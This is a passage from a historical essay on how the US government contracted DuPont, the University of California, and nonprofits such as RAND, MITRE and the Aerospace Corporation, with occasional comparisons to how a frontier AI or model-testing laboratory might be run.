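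The best-known dispute was over spare tubes. The 1943 memorandum describes about 1,500 tubes in each reactor, but DuPont built 2,004. Greenewalt had insisted on several hundred extra to allow for unforeseen needs. The Chicago scientists objected, as they thought this kind of caution only caused delay.

Hanford's first reactor, B, achieved a chain reaction on 26 September 1944. When the operators raised its power towards 9,000 kilowatts, the reaction weakened and then stopped. The cause was xenon-135, a gas that builds up inside a working reactor and absorbs the neutrons the reaction needs. Half of it decays in about nine hours, so the operators could restart the reactor after a wait, but the xenon would build up again. By 30 September someone at Hanford had suggested that the reactor was producing something that absorbed neutrons. On 3 October a Chicago physicist, Walter Zinn, produced the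 same effect in the small heavy-water reactor that Groves had allowed.

The remedy was to add more uranium, so that enough neutrons remained after the xenon absorbed some. By the end of November the reactor had reached only 124,000 kilowatts, about half its planned power. DuPont then fitted water connections to about 400 tubes that it had never expected to use. With 2,002 tubes loaded, the reactor reached full power on 4 February 1945.

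DuPont's later reviews emphasized this episode, and the company deserves most of the credit for the spare tubes. But the physicists had partly anticipated the danger. The memorandum that Chicago approved in 1943 warned that by-products might "poison" a reactor, though nobody predicted how strong the effect would be. Greenewalt's tubes were a general safety margin that happened to be large enough, and DuPont would probably have had to leave them out if its sponsor had forced it to build as cheaply or quickly as possible.

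### What the arrangement produced

The construction workforce peaked at nearly 45,000 in June 1944, and DuPont eventually devoted about 90 percent of its engineering staff and resources to the bomb project. Reactor B started up 21 months after the preliminary contract, and all three reactors were running by February 1945. Their plutonium fuelled the first nuclear test, in July, and the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki in August. By December 1946 the works had cost over $348 million, or about $4.4 billion in 2025 prices, roughly a thirteenth of the estimate given earlier for a one-gigawatt AI campus.

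The contract was only part of the reason for this speed. The project had priority for scarce materials. The government used war powers to take the land and move about 1,500 people off it. When a Senate committee under Harry Truman asked what Hanford was for, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop the inquiry. A company with the same contract in peacetime would have had none of these advantages.

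### The handover to General Electric

Groves and the secretary of war asked DuPont to stay on after the war, but Carpenter refused. He agreed only to a short extension, until the end of October 1946, because Congress was still arguing over the law that would create the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Groves considered the chemical company Monsanto as a replacement because it had some nuclear experience, but thought it was too small. He preferred General Electric, which needed a lot of persuading.

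General Electric accepted on 28 May 1946. It wanted full repayment of its costs and protection against liability, much as DuPont had. It also wanted the right to leave if the new atomic energy law imposed conditions it found unacceptable, with the company as sole judge. The government agreed to pay for a laboratory in Schenectady, New York, which General Electric would operate and where it could work on atomic power. DuPont had shown no interest in such a benefit, but General Electric hoped to make a business of atomic energy.

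DuPont formally withdrew by 1 September, and the handover went smoothly. Many of the engineers and technicians stayed, and some who had seen the xenon problem in 1944 were still working at Hanford forty years later. General Electric, the new operator, did run into trouble, but much of it came from the condition of the plant and from delays in the federal government. The graphite in the reactors was swelling, and the Army had shut down B Reactor in March 1946 to preserve it. The Senate did not confirm the new commission's members until April 1947, and for months General Electric had little direction about what to build next.

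### Savannah River, for another dollar

DuPont had vowed to stay out of the bomb business after the war, according to Atomic Archive, but it came back in 1950. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb the year before, and President Truman had approved work on a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted new reactors that could make more plutonium as well as tritium, a form of hydrogen used in hydrogen bombs, and it chose DuPont with little debate.

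Greenewalt, by then the company's president, insisted that Truman write a personal letter asking DuPont to build the hydrogen-bomb plant, because the company wanted proof that it had not sought the work. Truman wrote a short one, and DuPont reproduced it with his signature in publicity material and in papers for Congress. TIME reported in 1950 that the terms were the same as at Hanford, with a one-dollar fee, repayment of all costs and no patents for the company. It also reported that the government was pursuing three antitrust suits to break DuPont up, even though it needed a company large enough to build the plant.

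The Commission relied heavily on its contractor. DuPont's engineers drew up the shortlist of sites, and by the end of November 1950 they and the government had chosen land beside the Savannah River in South Carolina. The Commission's chairman privately told Congress that DuPont's experts had the power to decide, but a press release put more weight on the government's own review committee. DuPont finished the first reactor in July 1953, about two years after starting construction, and AIP dates the company's nuclear work at Hanford and Savannah River from 1945 to 1989. The wartime favour had become a long-term business relationship, though not a profitable one in the usual sense.

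### Why one dollar was enough

The emergency of the Second World War does not fully explain these terms, because DuPont accepted the same fee in 1950, when the Korean War had started but the country was not fighting for its survival. Both times, the president personally vouched for the work, which mattered to DuPont because it feared public anger more than it wanted the money. Refusing a normal fee was in the company's interest, because accepting one would have made the "merchant of death" charge harder to answer.

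DuPont could also refuse without hurting its business, because it made its money elsewhere, above all from nylon. The government was paying the wages of everyone DuPont sent to Hanford, so the main drawback for the company was that some of its best engineers were not working on other products.

The terms were also easier for DuPont to accept because it could not have sold plutonium to anyone else, so it gave up very little by handing over the product and the patents. General Electric saw a commercial future in the field, and it received a government-funded laboratory. An AI company would give up much more than either of them, because its models already have paying customers.

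### Indemnity and the operator's care

A company that earns nothing from a project and pays for none of the damage has little financial reason to be careful. It also has little reason to cut corners, since it cannot keep the savings. Its remaining motives are professional pride, its reputation and the safety of its own staff. At Hanford these were enough to prevent the most obvious kinds of disaster, but they did much less to prevent harm from the waste.

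In several cases DuPont was more cautious than the scientists. The Chicago laboratory had planned to build the pilot reactor in a forest about 20 miles west of the city centre, and its head thought the site safe. DuPont asked another Chicago physicist, John Wheeler, how far an accident might spread lethal radiation. He estimated five miles, and 8,750 people lived within that distance, so the company moved the reactor to Tennessee. At Hanford, Greenewalt asked early on how radioactive cooling water might affect swimmers and fish. DuPont built basins to hold the water until some of the radioactivity had decayed. Fermi and Wigner thought DuPont's engineers were slowing construction by insisting too much on exact measurements.

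Despite the indemnity, DuPont still worried about legal claims. Ten days after the company signed the preliminary contract, Greenewalt argued that it should build the pilot plant but let the university operate it. DuPont could then train its people there, he wrote, and "duck liability". His proposal was prudent for DuPont, but it moved the risk to the university without reducing it.

Waste was a harder test, because leaving it for later would not delay the bomb or blow up a reactor. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford* acknowledged that, at full capacity, the plant would need room for 25 million gallons of liquid waste for each year it ran. The liquid would be corrosive, give off heat for a long time and be too radioactive to put in the river or the ground. The plan was to store it indefinitely. The memorandum proposed no way to treat it, and the three parties had decided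 not to work on recovering the valuable uranium in the waste, because doing so would divert effort from making plutonium.

DuPont had no financial reason to press for anything better than tanks, because it would not own the waste or pay for its disposal, and it could leave soon after the war. But the indemnity was not the only cause. All three parties agreed to this plan, and the government was the one in a hurry. DuPont also ran the reactors for only about two years, while later operators produced plutonium and waste for decades.

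The sponsor did not make up for this either. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission was more concerned about the uranium it was losing in the waste tanks than about the tanks' radioactivity. Its production director complained that General Electric was building waste tanks and houses instead of concentrating on new production facilities. A stricter contract would not have helped much while the people enforcing it had these priorities.

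The government indemnified DuPont and the University of Chicago as its agents, but indemnifying them did not involve warning the smaller firms that worked for them. These firms handled radioactive material in the early 1940s at sites that the Department of Energy later reviewed. The people running the sites knew little or nothing about the materials or their dangers.

The government was left with the clean-up. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported in *Hanford Waste Treatment Plant* (2007) that the Energy Department was still building a plant to treat the waste, more than sixty years after reactor B started up. Bechtel had been working on the plant since December 2000 under a cost-plus-incentive-fee contract, in which the fee depends partly on how well the contractor meets agreed targets. DuPont's fee was one dollar, so the wartime government could hardly punish careless work by cutting the fee.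 It could inspect the plant, give orders or look for another operator, but it had no obvious replacement in the middle of the war.

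## Hiring a university: Los Alamos and the University of California

General Groves hired DuPont because it could design, build and run a plutonium plant by itself. He needed physicists for the laboratory that would design the bomb, and the government contracted with the University of California. The university was useful mainly as a civilian employer that physicists would accept. It did not build Los Alamos or choose its director, and its president did not know what the laboratory was for.

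### Physicists who refused to be soldiers

In 1942 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer was coordinating bomb research from Berkeley, while universities across the country ran the experiments. The researchers could not discuss secret work by telephone, and John Manley, who supervised the experiments, found the project impossible to manage at such distances. That September the project's leaders decided to bring the work together in one remote laboratory. Groves chose Oppenheimer as director and wanted the scientists to serve as Army officers, and Oppenheimer at first agreed.

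Many of the people Oppenheimer needed were already working on radar at MIT. On 30 January 1943 he met two of them, Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi, at a New York hotel. *"Military laboratory" evolves into academic outpost* (Seidel, 1993) reports that they were horrified to learn they would have to join the Army. They argued that a military laboratory would have to follow its superiors' orders in any dispute, and so lose its scientific independence. Oppenheimer warned Washington that if the MIT physicists refused, others who had already agreed to come might change their minds.

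Groves gave way, at least temporarily. In the *Groves-Conant Letter to Oppenheimer* (1943), he and James Conant, president of Harvard and a leader of the government's wartime research, promised a civilian laboratory under a contract with the University of California. Oppenheimer could show the letter to recruits. Under its terms, officers would take over the scientific posts once dangerous large-scale work began, no earlier than January 1944, but no civilian would have to accept a commission. Bacher joined and immediately submitted a resignation that would take effect if the laboratory became military. It never did, and Groves did not raise the subject again.

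Even with this concession, only 15 of the 33 physicists Oppenheimer pursued came to Los Alamos. Rabi stayed at MIT and served as a consultant. Edward Condon came as Oppenheimer's deputy but resigned over Groves's rules against sharing information between groups. Oppenheimer probably could not have staffed the laboratory without civilian employment, but it did not make up for everything else scientists disliked about secret work.

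### A contract for an unknown purpose

Seidel (1992), in *The University of California and the Mobilization of Science for National Defense*, calls the Los Alamos contract an afterthought. Officials first outlined it on 23 January 1943, after they had picked the site, the equipment and some of the staff. They described the work only as "certain investigations to be directed by Dr. J. R. Oppenheimer" and budgeted $150,000 for seven months. Robert Underhill, the university's chief finance officer, accepted the job for the university in New York on 20 February, and the final contract followed on 15 April.

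Underhill knew very little about what he had accepted. Officials told him that the laboratory would never have more than 250 people or cost more than $7.5 million a year, but by 1988 it employed almost 7,800. According to *Insuring the Bomb (1944)* (Wellerstein, 2012), he did not know which state it was in until February, when he got the Army to tell him because he had to buy insurance. In November 1943 the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence locked Underhill's office door, pulled down the curtains and told him about the atomic bomb. Lawrence hoped that Underhill would work faster and worry less about money if he knew how important the project was. Nobody told the university's president, Robert Sproul, who later got into trouble for speculating in public that the laboratory was making a death ray.

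The university therefore could not judge for itself whether the work was proper. It relied on the few professors who knew the secret, such as Oppenheimer and Lawrence, and they were running parts of the project.

Under the contract, the university employed the civilian staff and bought technical supplies. It had no representative at Los Alamos with authority close to Oppenheimer's or the Army commander's. The government owned the land, most of it since before the war, according to the Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory's *Manhattan District History* (1973). The commander managed the soldiers, provided living quarters and kept out trespassers. Oppenheimer directed the research and was responsible for secrecy among the civilians and their families.

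### Why the university stayed

Underhill wanted the university to leave as soon as possible. He had insisted on a clause ending the contract 90 days after the war, and by March 1944 he was telling Oppenheimer to plan for a gradual withdrawal. But Congress took until August 1946 to create the Atomic Energy Commission, and the university kept agreeing to extensions. Sproul said that year he would be glad to get rid of "bomb making, plutonium, and New Mexico". He also wanted to keep Lawrence close to the government's atomic work.

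By the autumn of 1947, Lawrence needed the Commission's goodwill because he had asked it for $9.6 million to build the Bevatron, a particle accelerator at Berkeley, and the new Brookhaven laboratory in New York was competing for the money. Underhill told Sproul that keeping Los Alamos might help Lawrence, but he wanted everyone to understand that the university was "simply lending a name". The Commission's general manager agreed in January 1948 that the university would act only as its agent, and Lawrence got his accelerator.

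The letters that Seidel quotes show that California's officers had many doubts about continuing with weapons work, and that the prospect of research money helped to overcome those doubts. Dale and Moy write instead that California had "few scruples" about it, in contrast to the University of Chicago, which gave up its production laboratory at Oak Ridge. Later presidents of the University of California described its management of Los Alamos purely as a public service, which was partly true but left out the university's interest in research money for the Bevatron, a particle accelerator at Berkeley.

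### What the university offered researchers

The University of California let scientists work at Los Alamos without joining the civil service, as any outside contractor could have. A university could also offer academic life, with open discussion, publication, visitors and close ties to a campus. The more of the laboratory's work was secret, the less of this its scientists could have.

The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the Special Committee of the Academic Senate* (1989) covers Los Alamos and Livermore, a weapons laboratory in California that the university had run since 1952. The Senate represents the faculty. Its committee found almost no restrictions on publishing unclassified research, but three-quarters of Los Alamos's budget paid for work in secure buildings, where visitors always needed an escort. Staff had no tenure, and the government set their main tasks.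 The Energy Department had to approve paid leave, as well as the salaries of about 3,500 higher-paid employees at the two laboratories.

Los Alamos had weaker links with the university's campuses than the contract between them might suggest. In fiscal 1995, scientists at the laboratory published jointly with 333 University of California professors and 1,215 from other universities. The laboratory had 49 research assistants from the University of California and 600 from other institutions. The University of California Academic Senate's *Report of the University Committee on Research Policy* (1996) gives these figures and warns that some of the joint publications may have been secret.

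The committee compared this with Oak Ridge, which a private corporation was then running. Almost half the professors in several science departments at the nearby University of Tennessee worked with the laboratory, and a dozen tenured professors held joint appointments. Few scientists at Los Alamos or Livermore had such appointments. The committee concluded that close collaboration was possible where a laboratory kept its secret work physically separate from its open work, and much harder where the two were mixed. Distance probably mattered too, since Los Alamos is in a different state from every University of California campus. A laboratory's layout and location seem to have mattered more than who operated it.

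Employees often said they valued the university. The 1989 committee interviewed everyone at the laboratories who asked for a meeting, and all of them wanted the university to stay. They praised the campus-like atmosphere and the staff benefits, and believed that the university discouraged the Energy Department from interfering. This is weak evidence, because people who ask to meet a committee may not be typical. Surveys of Los Alamos employees in 1992, 1994 and 1995 showed a lack of confidence in senior management, but they did not cover whether the university should stay, and someone could distrust the managers and still prefer a university to a company.

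Reviewers rated the research highly. In 1996 a council that advised the university's president rated the laboratories "excellent to outstanding", although its chair, the physicist Sidney Drell, told the regents, who governed the university, to treat numerical grades with scepticism. Outside reviewers who were angry about other failings agreed about the science. *History's Coils* (Pelfrey, 2018) reports that a presidential advisory board called the laboratories "national jewels" in 1999, even as it condemned their security. In 2003 an Energy Department review of business failures at Los Alamos found that the failures had not affected the science.

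None of this proves that the university was responsible for the quality. The outside experts the 1989 committee interviewed thought no other organisation would do better, but several thought others could do equally well. The change of operator in 2006 might have tested this, but good figures on how many scientists left are hard to find. The university also remained a partner in the new operating company, so even a sharp change would have been difficult to interpret.

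### Independence without control

In the 1970s and 1980s, university presidents David Saxon and David Gardner defended the university's role on principle. They said that the U.S. president and Congress should decide whether the country needed nuclear weapons. If it did, they argued, a university could protect the scientists' intellectual freedom and help the government get unbiased advice about the weapons.

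The university had almost no influence over the work and left the laboratory directors to negotiate programmes and budgets with the Energy Department. Gardner preferred this, and told the 1989 committee that it was "inconceivable" for the university to advise the government on choosing between weapons. The department did not want more university oversight either. When Saxon proposed it in 1981, a senior official replied that a weapons contractor should carry out its duties without subjecting them to "the crucible of public debate".

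Gardner had a point, because nobody had elected the university to set nuclear policy. But if it was not going to influence the programme, its claim to independence depended on protecting scientists who disagreed with their managers, which it often failed to do. Roy Woodruff, a manager at Livermore, lost his position after criticising the physicist Edward Teller during the debate over missile defence. Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist, lost his security clearance over an article that officials said contained secrets. According to the Academic Senate's 1996 committee, all the material had already appeared in the Congressional Record. The committee found little evidence that the university had protected such critics from harassment.

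The university also had little financial reason to intervene, because the Energy Department paid the legal costs when employees sued the laboratory for unfair treatment. A single case could cost $1 million. The university's chief administrators for the laboratories came from the laboratories and later returned to them. Another 30 to 35 former laboratory employees worked in the university's oversight section. They presumably understood the work better than outsiders would have, but many had reason to avoid offending their past and future employers. As late as November 2002, managers at Los Alamos fired two employees who had been in contact with the Energy Department about suspected business irregularities. A university review team heard about the firings over lunch on the first day of a visit to investigate the laboratory's management.

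William Frazer, a senior vice president of the university, thought its involvement allowed a wider range of opinion at the laboratories, but he said they would never give a fully balanced view. The physicist Walter Kohn, who served on the 1989 committee, was more sceptical. He told The Scientist, in *U of California Debates Its Role in Managing Federal Weapons Labs*, that nobody had ever documented more open discussion at Los Alamos and Livermore than at laboratories under other operators. Kohn's argument is stronger, because the university had run the laboratories for decades and should have had examples.

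The management fee was too small to explain why the university put up with the criticism. In fiscal 1989 the university received $12.25 million for managing the two laboratories, less than one percent of their combined budgets. About $2.4 million covered its costs, and the state of California took more than half of the rest. In return, Gardner spent about two weeks a year on the laboratories' affairs, and the senior vice president for academic affairs spent up to a fifth of his time on them.

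### What the faculty voted for

The Vietnam War led many professors to question the arrangement. In 1970 a faculty committee under the political scientist Paul Zinner called the university a "benevolent absentee landlord". All but one of the committee's members wanted the university to stay and take more control, and the faculty agreed. Over the next 34 years the faculty voted several more times, with different results.

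| Year | Proposal | Faculty vote | What the university did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | End the relationship | 1,712 for, 2,278 against | Kept the laboratories |
| 1970 | Change the contracts to give the university a larger role | 2,810 for, 984 against | Set up advisory committees, but barely changed the 1972 contract |
| 1990 | Phase out management of the weapons laboratories | 64.4% for, 35.6% against | Renewed the contracts |
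| 1996 | Keep managing the laboratories | 61% for, 39% against | Kept the laboratories |
| 2004 | Bid to keep the laboratories | 67% for, 21% against | Decided in 2005 to bid for Los Alamos |

In 1978 a second committee tried to give the university real authority. It proposed a board of overseers, including regents and professors, that would continually review the laboratories' programmes. The Energy Department opposed the idea, and Congress renamed both laboratories "national laboratories" to emphasise that they belonged to the country. The university dropped the proposal and made smaller changes, such as appointing a special assistant for laboratory affairs.

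By 1989 many professors had given up on reform. Six of the eight members of that year's committee wanted the university to phase out its management. The faculty then voted on the question, and a clear majority favored phasing out. Turnout was 45 percent, one of the highest on record. The chair of the faculty's Academic Council told the regents that 28 percent were for phasing out, 15 percent were against and 57 percent were "other". The "other" group seems to have consisted mostly of people who had not voted, and including them made a majority of almost two to one look like a minority.

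Gardner urged the regents to renew anyway, arguing that leaving could endanger laboratories that had become important to national security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UC President Asks Renewal of Pacts for Weapon Labs*. In November 1992 the regents approved new five-year contracts by 16 votes to 1, the Los Angeles Times reported in *UC Renews Pacts With Energy, Weapons Labs* (1992). The university also tried to win over the faculty by spending contract money on an institute that studied conflict and cooperation between countries.

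The faculty's opinion changed after the Cold War. In 1996 its research committee again recommended leaving, but the Academic Council preferred to reform the arrangement, according to Notice's *UC Should Retain Management Of DOE Labs, Council Says* (1996). Most voters sided with the council. By 2004 support was stronger still among the 3,271 professors who answered a poll, according to the University of California Academic Senate's *UC Faculty Senate Endorses Competition for National Labs* (2004). Supporters cited opportunities for joint research, the quality of the unclassified science and the university's history of public service.

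The professors had endorsed the university staying on as manager, but only about a quarter wanted it to share management with an industrial company. The Energy Department now required any bidder to have a partner for the business side. The regents voted 11 to 1 to compete for Los Alamos, as Su reported in *Board approves bid* (2005), and the university's bid included three companies.

### How MIT separated from a laboratory

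MIT made a different choice under similar pressure. Its Instrumentation Laboratory had designed the navigation system for the Apollo spacecraft and guidance systems for the Navy's nuclear missiles. After large protests in 1969, MIT decided to give up the laboratory. It became an independent nonprofit in 1973 as the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory and kept working on missile guidance. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also did secret military research but was on an Air Force base outside the city.

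The separation freed MIT from responsibility for the missile work without stopping the work. It suggests that an established laboratory can survive without being part of a university. That weakens Gardner's warning that the University of California would put its laboratories at risk by leaving, although Los Alamos was much larger and designed the warheads themselves. In 1979, the Energy Department's advisory board had wanted the university to stay, but said that an independent nonprofit should be the first alternative to consider if it left.

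The Office of Technology Assessment described a wider movement of secret research from universities to independent nonprofits, and Draper's separation fits that pattern. Lincoln was an exception, and a university may find it easier to tolerate a laboratory at some distance from campus.

### A university-run AI laboratory

In 1943 many of the physicists the government wanted worked for universities or in wartime laboratories that universities ran. A university contract let them move to Los Alamos without leaving academia. The recruiting letter also promised them much the same treatment under the military draft as scientists on other civilian war projects. A whole research team from Princeton joined after the government cancelled its project. Universities owned much of the equipment the laboratory needed, and Los Alamos borrowed a cyclotron from Harvard, two accelerators from Wisconsin and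 another from Illinois.

Most of these advantages would not carry over to frontier AI, because a university could not bring the leading developers or their computers with it. Researchers would not avoid military service by leaving an AI company for the laboratory, and they might have to take a large pay cut. A university could still attract professors, students and people who want to publish, which would be more useful for a laboratory that studies or tests models than for one trying to build the most powerful model.

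Even those people would need some work they could discuss openly. The comparison between Los Alamos and Oak Ridge suggests putting unclassified research in separate buildings outside the security fence, where students and visitors could work normally. This would be easier for research on testing methods than for work on the weights of a secret model. If nearly everything had to stay inside the fence, the university would mostly provide payroll and staff benefits, which a nonprofit could do as well.

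A university might also refuse. In 1990 the University of California's advisory committee recommended renewing the contracts, but admitted that the university would probably not take on such a role if it were starting fresh. A civilian testing laboratory would be easier to accept than a weapons laboratory, especially if the university could publish the results.

A university would have no models to sell, but it could have other interests. Lawrence wanted an accelerator, and a modern university might want computing time or research grants from the companies whose models it was testing. The contract would have to limit such gifts, or at least require the university to disclose them.

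The university would also need the right to see the whole programme and a way to protect employees who disagree with their managers or the government, and it should ask for both before it signs. The University of California was in its strongest position in 1947, when it wanted to leave and the Atomic Energy Commission had not arranged for anyone else to run Los Alamos. It used that position to reduce its own responsibilities and help Lawrence get the Bevatron. Thirty years later it asked for real oversight, and the government refused.

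## Separating advisers from sellers: RAND, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation

The University of California sold no weapons, so nobody feared that its advice would favour its own products. After the war the Air Force often had to rely on advisers who worked for weapons manufacturers. It eventually moved much of this advisory work into nonprofit corporations, of which RAND, MITRE and the Aerospace Corporation are the best known.

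A government that buys complicated weapons needs help writing the specifications, reviewing the confidential designs and prices that rival companies submit, recommending a winner and checking the winner's work. An adviser that also makes weapons could write specifications to suit its own products, or use a rival's ideas in its next bid. This organizational conflict of interest comes from the adviser's business, so firing a dishonest employee would not remove it. It does harm even when everyone behaves well, because rivals cannot see how the adviser uses their information. They may hold some back, and the government then gets worse advice.

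### RAND leaves Douglas Aircraft

In 1945 General Henry "Hap" Arnold, commander of the Army Air Forces, wanted to keep some of the wartime scientists working on long-range military problems. Officials who met that October doubted that a university would want such secret work, or that scientists would accept civil service pay or direct military management. They decided to start the work inside an existing company and chose Douglas Aircraft. The Office of Technology Assessment notes that Arnold's son had married Donald Douglas's daughter, which made the arrangement easier. In March 1946 Douglas received a $10 million contract for Project RAND, a programme of research on intercontinental warfare.

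Project RAND gave some of its work to Boeing and Northrop, but Douglas's competitors still viewed the project with suspicion. Douglas thought the government, anxious to look fair, had denied it contracts it would otherwise have won, so it was glad to let the project go.

The Air Force's chief of staff approved making RAND an independent nonprofit in February 1948, according to *RAND Corporation*, a history from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. RAND incorporated in May, and the contract and about 300 employees had moved from Douglas by November. To help it get started, the Ford Foundation lent it $1 million interest-free and guaranteed a bank loan, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *RAND Corporation*.

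The Air Force met the same problem again in the 1950s. It had hired Corvey Engineering to study future weapons, and then Melpar, which sold test equipment to the Defense Department, bought the firm. Melpar put the analysts in a separate office, but other companies and part of the Air Force still objected. In 1958 RAND helped turn the group into a nonprofit called Analytic Services. An adviser can therefore lose its independence when it is sold, even if its work doesn't change.

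RAND protected its neutrality partly by refusing to take part in analysis that could lead to a contract for a particular company. An Air Force study criticized this refusal as early as 1952. The Air Force still needed somebody to compare bids and supervise manufacturers.

### MITRE takes over from MIT

MITRE began with SAGE, an air defence system that used computers to combine radar reports and direct weapons against Soviet bombers. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had developed it. By 1958 most of the remaining work was getting equipment from many manufacturers to run together at operational sites.

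MIT declined this work because it and many of Lincoln's staff thought a university in peacetime should concentrate on the earlier stages of research, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Tech Trailblazers* (1984). MIT had nothing to sell and so no conflict of interest, but the Air Force had to avoid creating one when it chose a replacement. It had too few experts to do the job itself, and it did not want to give the job to a profit-making contractor.

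The solution was a new nonprofit, MITRE, built from Lincoln's Computer Systems Division. It was founded on 1 July 1958, the day the first SAGE center began operating in New Jersey. This was probably the easiest of the three separations, because the parent wanted to give up the work and an existing division could continue it.

### Ramo-Wooldridge and the Atlas missile

The Aerospace Corporation had a much harder start. It grew out of a company that Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge founded in 1953 after leaving Hughes Aircraft. Thompson Products, which made car and aircraft parts, provided the money. According to *The Legacy of TRW and Space Park* (Hromas, 2008), Thompson controlled 49 percent of the shares and the founders 51 percent.

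Within a year this tiny company was directing the engineering of Atlas, an intercontinental missile. In February 1954, a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann had told the Air Force that the project needed an unusually capable group of scientists and engineers in charge. The aircraft manufacturer Convair was already working on Atlas, but the committee thought no aircraft company had enough scientific depth to run the whole programme.

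In July Donald Quarles, an assistant secretary of defense, said Ramo-Wooldridge could either be a small advisory staff while an aircraft company took charge, or direct the engineering itself and grow as large as the job required. The Air Force put Ramo-Wooldridge in charge but barred it from developing or producing the missile or any of its components, which other companies would build. Air Force planners argued that a new company with no missile to sell could judge the manufacturers objectively.

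The bar on hardware removed the most obvious temptation but left gaps. The Office of Technology Assessment says it did not apply to Thompson Products, which had a large stake in Ramo-Wooldridge and could sell parts for the missiles. The bar also covered missiles but not spacecraft, and in 1958 and 1959 Ramo-Wooldridge's missile division, by then a subsidiary called Space Technology Laboratories (STL), built the Pioneer 1 and Explorer 6 spacecraft. Thompson and Ramo-Wooldridge merged in 1958 to form the company later known as TRW, and Air & Space Forces Magazine says the Air Force then extended the bar to the whole merged company.

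This made the bar on selling missile hardware much more expensive for TRW. Because its subsidiary STL advised the Air Force, TRW's factories could not sell such hardware to the missile and space programme, the costliest defence programme the country had ever undertaken. Rivals were also unhappy, because STL helped to evaluate their bids and the Air Force gave it access to their confidential data. Gruntman (2004), in *TRW and The Aerospace Corporation*, writes that internal barriers between STL and its parent did not stop rivals from alleging an unfair advantage.

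The missile staff grew from 170 people in 1954 to 1,961 in 1957. In September 1959 a House subcommittee recommended turning STL into a nonprofit like RAND.

### What the Millikan committee found

The secretary of the Air Force asked for a review that same month. Clark Millikan of the California Institute of Technology chaired it, and the members included the aviator Charles Lindbergh and Jerome Wiesner of MIT. Executives from Hughes Aircraft and Bendix Aviation also took part, so the panel had commercial interests of its own. The committee heard from TRW and STL, and from Convair, Boeing, Lockheed and other contractors. Its conclusions appeared in January 1960 as the U.S. Air Force's *Report of the Secretary of the Air Force Management Study Committee*.

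The committee was convinced that the arrangement had worked extremely well, citing how quickly the Atlas and Thor missiles had become operational. It advised against a general return to older methods. But STL had grown far beyond the original plan, partly because the Air Force kept giving it jobs outside its main task. Many feared that it would become a government arsenal for advanced weapons. The committee thought this growth and the uncertainty about STL's purpose were starting to harm its work.

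Some of this was unfair to STL. Quarles had said in 1954 that an organisation directly responsible for the engineering would have to be as big as the programme needed. The Air Force accepted that condition and then added more programmes.

The committee expected the Air Force to need outside help for the foreseeable future with planning, initial designs, judging contractors' proposals and monitoring their progress. It wanted a civilian contractor to provide this help from a privileged, long-term position and to be "basically non-competitive". This ruled out competing in experimental systems and new technical approaches as well as production, so an adviser that gave up its factories but still competed for design work would not be neutral. Companies in the ordinary market would eventually take over the detailed engineering of each missile.

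The formal report called for an urgent "reorientation" of STL. The blunter statement, that STL should not continue in its present form, comes from notes attached to the report. The committee warned that these notes were not part of the report and that not every member agreed with them. They set four criteria for a successor:

- It should have the highest possible technical competence, which in practice meant civilian staff outside the civil service.
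- It should be able to help with policy, planning, the evaluation of proposals and the monitoring of programmes.
- It should be able to take on some detailed engineering in special cases.
- It should have no possible competitive advantage over the companies that supplied the Air Force.

The notes also covered the practical difficulties of separating STL from TRW. Only the Air Force could limit a nonprofit's growth, because it decided how much work to assign. The fee formula might make a profit-making company easier to restrain. Much of STL's tangible value to TRW was in its buildings, which the Air Force's missile staff also occupied, so the notes suggested that the Air Force buy or lease them. Employees would need comparable pay and insurance, and pension credit for their years at STL.

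In a late comment that at least two others supported, one member warned that key engineers might hesitate to commit their careers to a body that could only ever advise. If the Air Force forced them to choose too quickly, it could lose the people who made the organisation worth preserving. The member wanted a gradual change, without major disruption to urgent missile projects.

### Creating the Aerospace Corporation

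TRW did not want to give up STL, so instead of converting it, the Air Force asked a group of private citizens to organise a new nonprofit with its own trustees. The nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, was formed in early June 1960. Within days it had a $1 million contract and a $5 million advance from the Air Force, so unlike RAND, it did not need a foundation's help.

The Aerospace Corporation had 15 people after its first month, 126 a week later and more than 1,700 after six months, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. About three-quarters came from STL, which would be roughly 1,300 people. Hromas reports that 1,700 of STL's 3,680 employees moved, but that figure may be Aerospace's total staff rather than the number who transferred. Either way, a large part of STL stayed with TRW.

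Aerospace bought STL's new research center in El Segundo, near Los Angeles, and gave STL a subcontract to continue some of the work until Aerospace could take over. STL kept responsibility for the missiles already under way, Atlas, Titan and Minuteman, so those programs did not have to change engineers. The Air Force's contracts with manufacturers gave Aerospace the right to enter their facilities, talk to their staff and see their information.

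In its first annual report, the Aerospace Corporation described a role close to the one the Millikan committee had recommended. It would analyse future systems, prepare their initial specifications and supervise development in general terms. Private companies would do the detailed engineering, unless the secretary of the Air Force approved an exception.

TRW benefited from the separation because STL was now free to compete for satellites. In December 1960 the company broke ground on a large new site for building them, and its first two Vela satellites went into orbit in 1963. The split ended the financial tie, but it could do little about the personal loyalties of Aerospace engineers, many of whom had friends and former colleagues at a company that now competed for Air Force space contracts.

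The split did not solve the problem of size either. By the end of 1962 Aerospace employed 4,275 people, more than STL had before the split. A House committee had already complained that Aerospace's salaries were excessive and its planned staff too large, and had capped its funding.

### The attempt to sell Aerospace

In August 1996 Aerospace announced plans to merge with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), an engineering company with 22,000 employees. SAIC would invest more than $200 million, partly in research and partly in shares for Aerospace's staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Aerospace Corp. Plans For-Profit Conversion*. Aerospace's president, Pete Aldridge, said that falling support from the government and Congress had hurt morale. The merger would let Aerospace sell its services to the growing commercial space industry.

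The conflict of interest arose before the deal was complete. Aerospace was due to advise the Pentagon on rival bids for a new series of missile-tracking satellites. Washington Technology's *SAIC's Great Hunger* (1996) quotes an industry official as saying that defence officials removed Aerospace from these deliberations because SAIC had teamed up with one of the bidders.

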